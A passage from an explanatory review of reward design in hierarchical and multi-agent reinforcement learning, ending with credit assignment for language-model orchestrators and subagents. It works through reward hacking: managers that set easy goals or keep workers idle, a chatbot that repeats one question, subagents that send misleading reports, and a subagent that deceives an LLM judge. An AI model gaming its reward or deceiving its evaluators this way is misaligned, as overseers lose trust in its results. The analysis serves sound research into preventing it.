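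This remedy only covers side effects that the designer thinks of in advance. Mixing in the task reward covers the others too, as long as the task reward reflects them. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, argue that a worker with only a pseudo-reward disregards its effect on the task reward, and they gave both levels of a chatbot the task reward for this reason. The manager chooses a list of numbers z that represents the content of the next reply, and the worker chooses the words a. Training increases

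αRᵐ ln p(z | s) + βRʷ ln π(a | z, s)

where s is the conversation so far, Rᵐ and Rʷ are the returns of manager and worker, and α and β are their weights. Each level becomes more likely to repeat choices that a high return followed.

The formula allows different rewards for the two levels, but the experiments gave both the same ones, for qualities such as positive sentiment, asking questions and avoiding toxic language. No version hid the task reward from the worker, so the results don't show whether mixing reduces side effects. The ablation instead prevented the worker's updates from changing the manager's network. People gave that version a total of 12.24 on four seven-point scales, compared with 14.49 for the full version and 14.27 for the chatbot before reinforcement learning.

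A worker that receives the task reward is also exposed to its flaws. When Saleh and colleagues trained a chatbot only at the level of words, with a reward for asking questions, it learned to ask the same question over and over. Its total rating was 9.80, compared with 14.14 for the two-level chatbot with the same reward.

### Managers that set easy goals

If a manager earns reward when its worker succeeds, it has a reason to set goals that the worker can easily reach. In the formulation by Wang and colleagues, the manager gets a reward if the worker reaches the target and a penalty if it doesn't, and a further reward or penalty for winning or losing the game. Suppose each of these is +1 or −1, and the part for reaching the target has weight w. For a game with one target, the manager's expected reward is

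w(2p − 1) + (2q − 1)

where p is the probability that the worker reaches the target and q is the probability that the agent wins. An easy goal then beats a useful one if

w > (q_useful − q_easy) / (p_easy − p_useful)

For example, the worker might reach a useful target half the time and go on to win 40% of games. The manager's expected reward for setting that target is −0.2, whatever the weight w. If the worker always reaches an easy target but never goes on to win, the manager's expected reward for setting it is w − 1. The easy target is better for the manager once w is above 0.8, so with equal weights the manager would learn to lose every game. If the manager has time to set three easy targets in a game and gets a reward for each, the threshold falls to about 0.27.

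This behaviour follows from the formula, but the experiments couldn't have produced it. Wang and colleagues trained the manager separately from the worker, to predict the order in which a randomly moving agent had visited the right item and monster in successful games. The manager never received a reward for a reached target. Together, the manager and worker won 84.2% of games on the small grid and 95.7% on the large one, about what the worker achieved when given the correct targets.

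#### The case for inter-level cooperation

Kreidieh and colleagues trained a manager whose objective also included the worker's return, multiplied by a weight λ. The training program passes the worker's value estimates back through the goal to the manager's network, so the manager learns how a small change in a goal would affect the worker.

Besides improving apple gathering, as described earlier, the added term helped in a traffic simulation where a few automated cars had to smooth out stop-and-go waves on a single-lane road. The return was 4,546 with it and 3,852 without it. With the term, a two-legged robot learned to dribble a ball to a target in half as many steps as with HIRO. In Ant Maze, the term made little difference when the robot only had to walk forward, but it sped up learning for more distant targets. The workers' own returns also rose.

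The objection is that λ creates the same incentive as w. If the worker's reward is the negative distance to its target, as in HIRO, the manager can maximise the added term by telling the worker to stay where it is. Suppose a useful goal is ten metres away and the worker covers one metre per step. The distances after each step add up to 45, so the worker's undiscounted return is −45, compared with 0 for staying put. If the useful goal brings an extra 0.5 of task reward on average, the manager does better by keeping the worker in place once λ is above 0.5/45, or about 0.011.

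In experiments by Kreidieh and colleagues, learning slowed or stopped at large weights. They attribute this to the worker's part of the update becoming too strong a signal for the manager. Easy goals could also explain it, but they should have raised the worker's return, which was not much higher at large weights than at the best weight. So there is good evidence that a small weight helps, but no clear evidence that a large one fails because the manager sets easy goals.

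A designer can instead require goals to be reachable and leave reachability out of the reward. *SCOPE* (2025) does this in text environments, where a manager proposes subgoals that the worker must be able to carry out. Training rewards the manager for reaching the final goal and favours using fewer subgoals, so an easy but useless subgoal lengthens the sequence without benefiting the manager.

### Workers and managers that compete

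Workers with separate goals can get in each other's way. For example, two workers' routes might cross at a narrow doorway, with each worker getting a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its target. If both take care, each needs 6 steps. If one barges through, it needs 5 and the other needs 9. If both barge, they jam in the doorway and need 8 each. Barging is better for each worker whatever the other does, so both learn to barge. The manager, whose reward is −1 for every step either worker takes, then gets −16 instead of −12. A penalty of more than 1 for barging would remove the incentive to barge.

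Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, studied managers with several workers acting at once. In one task, a "speaker" can see which coloured landmark each "listener" should go to but can't move, while the listeners can move but don't know their targets. The speaker acts as manager and gets a reward that falls with the listeners' distance from their true targets. Each listener's reward falls with its distance from the landmark that the speaker assigned to it. One comparison was with MADDPG, in which all the agents receive the task reward and training uses everyone's observations and actions. The other was with DDPG, where each agent learns from the task reward on its own. These were the average rewards per episode at the end of training:

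| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

With six landmarks, an agent that always goes to the middle of them scores −18.95, and neither alternative beat that with ten listeners. When ten listeners share a reward, nine-tenths of it depends on what the others do, whereas a feudal listener's reward depends on its own distance. The improvement also depended on the manager keeping each goal for several steps. Without this, the feudal agents did about as well as MADDPG in the task with one listener and 12 landmarks.

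The listeners in that task had little reason to compete. In a second task, three large agents had to cover three of six landmarks without colliding. Ahilan and Dayan gave the collision penalties to the workers and only the task reward to the manager. The feudal agents covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG agents, and MADDPG and DDPG agents collided over four times as often. Separate rewards didn't lead to harmful competition here. But the other agents shared a reward, so the comparison doesn't show how feudal workers would have behaved without the penalties.

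Under this division, the manager isn't penalized for collisions, so its only reason to avoid assigning targets that make the workers' paths cross is that a collision may delay them. Ahilan and Dayan acknowledge that their reward hiding is incomplete and that separate rewards introduce some competition, which they think can sometimes help. For cases where the interests of managers and workers differ, they point to principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay someone whose aims differ from one's own.

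#### Paying workers by their manager's advantage

Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tie each worker's reward to its effect on the manager's prospects. The worker's reward is its superior's advantage, a measure of how much better things went than the superior expected:

A = r + γV(after) − V(before)

In a two-level hierarchy, r is the task reward that the worker collects while the goal lasts. V(before) and V(after) are the manager's estimates of future reward at the start and end of that period. The program divides A equally among the worker's steps.

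Suppose a goal lasts five steps, γ is close to 1 and V(before) is 10. If the worker collects a reward of 3 and leaves a situation worth 9, the advantage is 2 and the worker gets 0.4 per step. If it collects 4 but uses up resources and leaves a situation worth only 5, the advantage is −1 and it gets −0.2 per step. The rule therefore penalizes side effects that reduce later task reward without anyone having to list them, provided that the manager's estimates reflect them.

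Marzi and colleagues prove that maximising each level's reward also maximises the agents' return from the task. The proofs assume that one level learns while the others stay fixed, that the discount factors are close to 1 and that goals don't last too long. In practice, all levels learn at the same time. The manager also has to learn V, so if it overestimates the value of a situation, a worker can earn reward by bringing that situation about.

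In a three-level hierarchy, sub-managers direct groups of workers, and Marzi and colleagues warn that badly chosen rewards can make sub-managers compete. For instance, two sub-managers might each manage half a field and earn the total that their workers collect. If a worker in the eastern half would collect 2 there and 5 in the western half, the eastern sub-manager would lose 2 by letting it go, so it keeps the worker and the team loses 3. Marzi and colleagues base the top manager's reward on the average per worker, so a group doesn't score higher just because it is larger. A sub-manager gets a share of the top manager's advantage plus the task reward of the worker it is directing.

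They tested workers' rewards in a foraging task with ten agents and two levels. An agent gets an immediate reward for eating a resource, but if it delivers the resource to a fixed place instead, the episode lasts longer and everyone can collect more. The table gives average returns over eight runs, with standard deviations:

| Worker's reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage | 1467 ± 183 | 1221 ± 138 | 1168 ± 155 |
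| Advantage plus task reward | 1682 ± 290 | 768 ± 435 | 381 ± 12 |
| Task reward | 565 ± 217 | 446 ± 9 | 375 ± 14 |

Unlike in the broken decoration example, mixing in the task reward did harm here. In the hard version, it lowered the return almost to that of workers with the task reward alone. This is probably because the task reward comes immediately for eating but much later for delivering, so adding it restores the incentive to eat. Mixing in another reward is therefore not always safe, even when that reward is the task's own.

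In a second task, groups of three to seven robots explored an area, and it made little difference which of these rewards the workers got. But hiding the workers' task reward from the sub-managers reduced the return, from 121 to 67 with seven robots, because a sub-manager could no longer learn which of its goals had helped.

### Dividing reward among language-model agents

Developers now build similar hierarchies from language models. An orchestrator splits up a job, sends the parts to subagents and combines their results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how such teams learn. Of the 84 works it collects, 23 assign reward or credit to individual agents, 10 to roles, 8 to the orchestrator, 5 to turns and 2 to single messages. The collection is selective, so these counts don't describe the whole field, but they suggest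 there is little evidence about how to reward an orchestrator.

Zhang considers Kimi K2.5 the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. It can direct up to 100 subagents, which its developers kept fixed while they trained the orchestrator. This prevented the subagents from learning to exploit a reward, but also from learning to give the orchestrator more useful results.

Other systems train both levels. In *Multi²* (2026), a planner sets subgoals in text-based household and crafting tasks, and the level below gets an internal reward of 1 for each one it completes. The task reward comes only when the whole task succeeds. On its own, the internal reward gives the lower level no reason to save an ingredient that a later subgoal needs. *HiPER* (2026) uses one language model for both levels. At each step, the model decides whether to keep its current subgoal, writes a new one if necessary,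 and chooses an action. The method divides the learning signal among these decisions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes a system with separate credit for agents that plan, answer and rewrite queries.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) assigns credit using Shapley values, which divide a team's result according to what each member adds, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Suppose a planner alone would score 0, a worker alone 0.4 and the two together 1. The planner adds 0 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its share is 0.3 and the worker's is 0.7. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, accuracy was 47.00% without this credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only and 50.76% with credit for both. The combined gain of 3.76 points is more than twice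 the sum of the separate gains, so the two levels seem to improve most when they learn together. These figures do not measure how often one agent gained at another's expense.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, address such a conflict. Their main agent sends research questions to subagents, which search the web and report back. The only team reward is for a correct final answer. If every agent shares the credit for that answer, a subagent that sends a misleading report still gains when the main agent succeeds despite it, and one that sends a useful report loses when the main agent fails to use it.

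Their method first compares several attempts at the same question. An attempt's team advantage A is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. A separate language model then judges each subagent's report against its evidence and the known answer, without seeing the team's final answer. Before dividing by the number of subagents that still have credit, the method adjusts A as follows:

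- For a helpful report, the subagent gets A if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
- For a harmful report, the subagent gets A if it is negative and 0 otherwise.
- For a neutral report, or if the judge is less than 80% confident, the subagent gets A.

If one attempt in four is correct, A is about 1.73 for that attempt and −0.58 for the others. A subagent that finds the key fact in a failed attempt gets −0.58 under shared credit and 0 under this rule. A subagent that gives a misleading report in the successful attempt also gets 0 instead of 1.73.

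Wu and colleagues report that accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, was 2.49 percentage points higher than with shared credit. They also report 24.5% fewer steps, counting the main agent's steps and those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. This is the most direct evidence that shared credit makes such teams perform worse, although the gain in accuracy is modest. The rule also limits what a subagent can gain by deceiving the judge. A subagent whose report is wrongly judged helpful avoids the penalty for a failed attempt, but it earns a positive reward only if the team's answer is correct.
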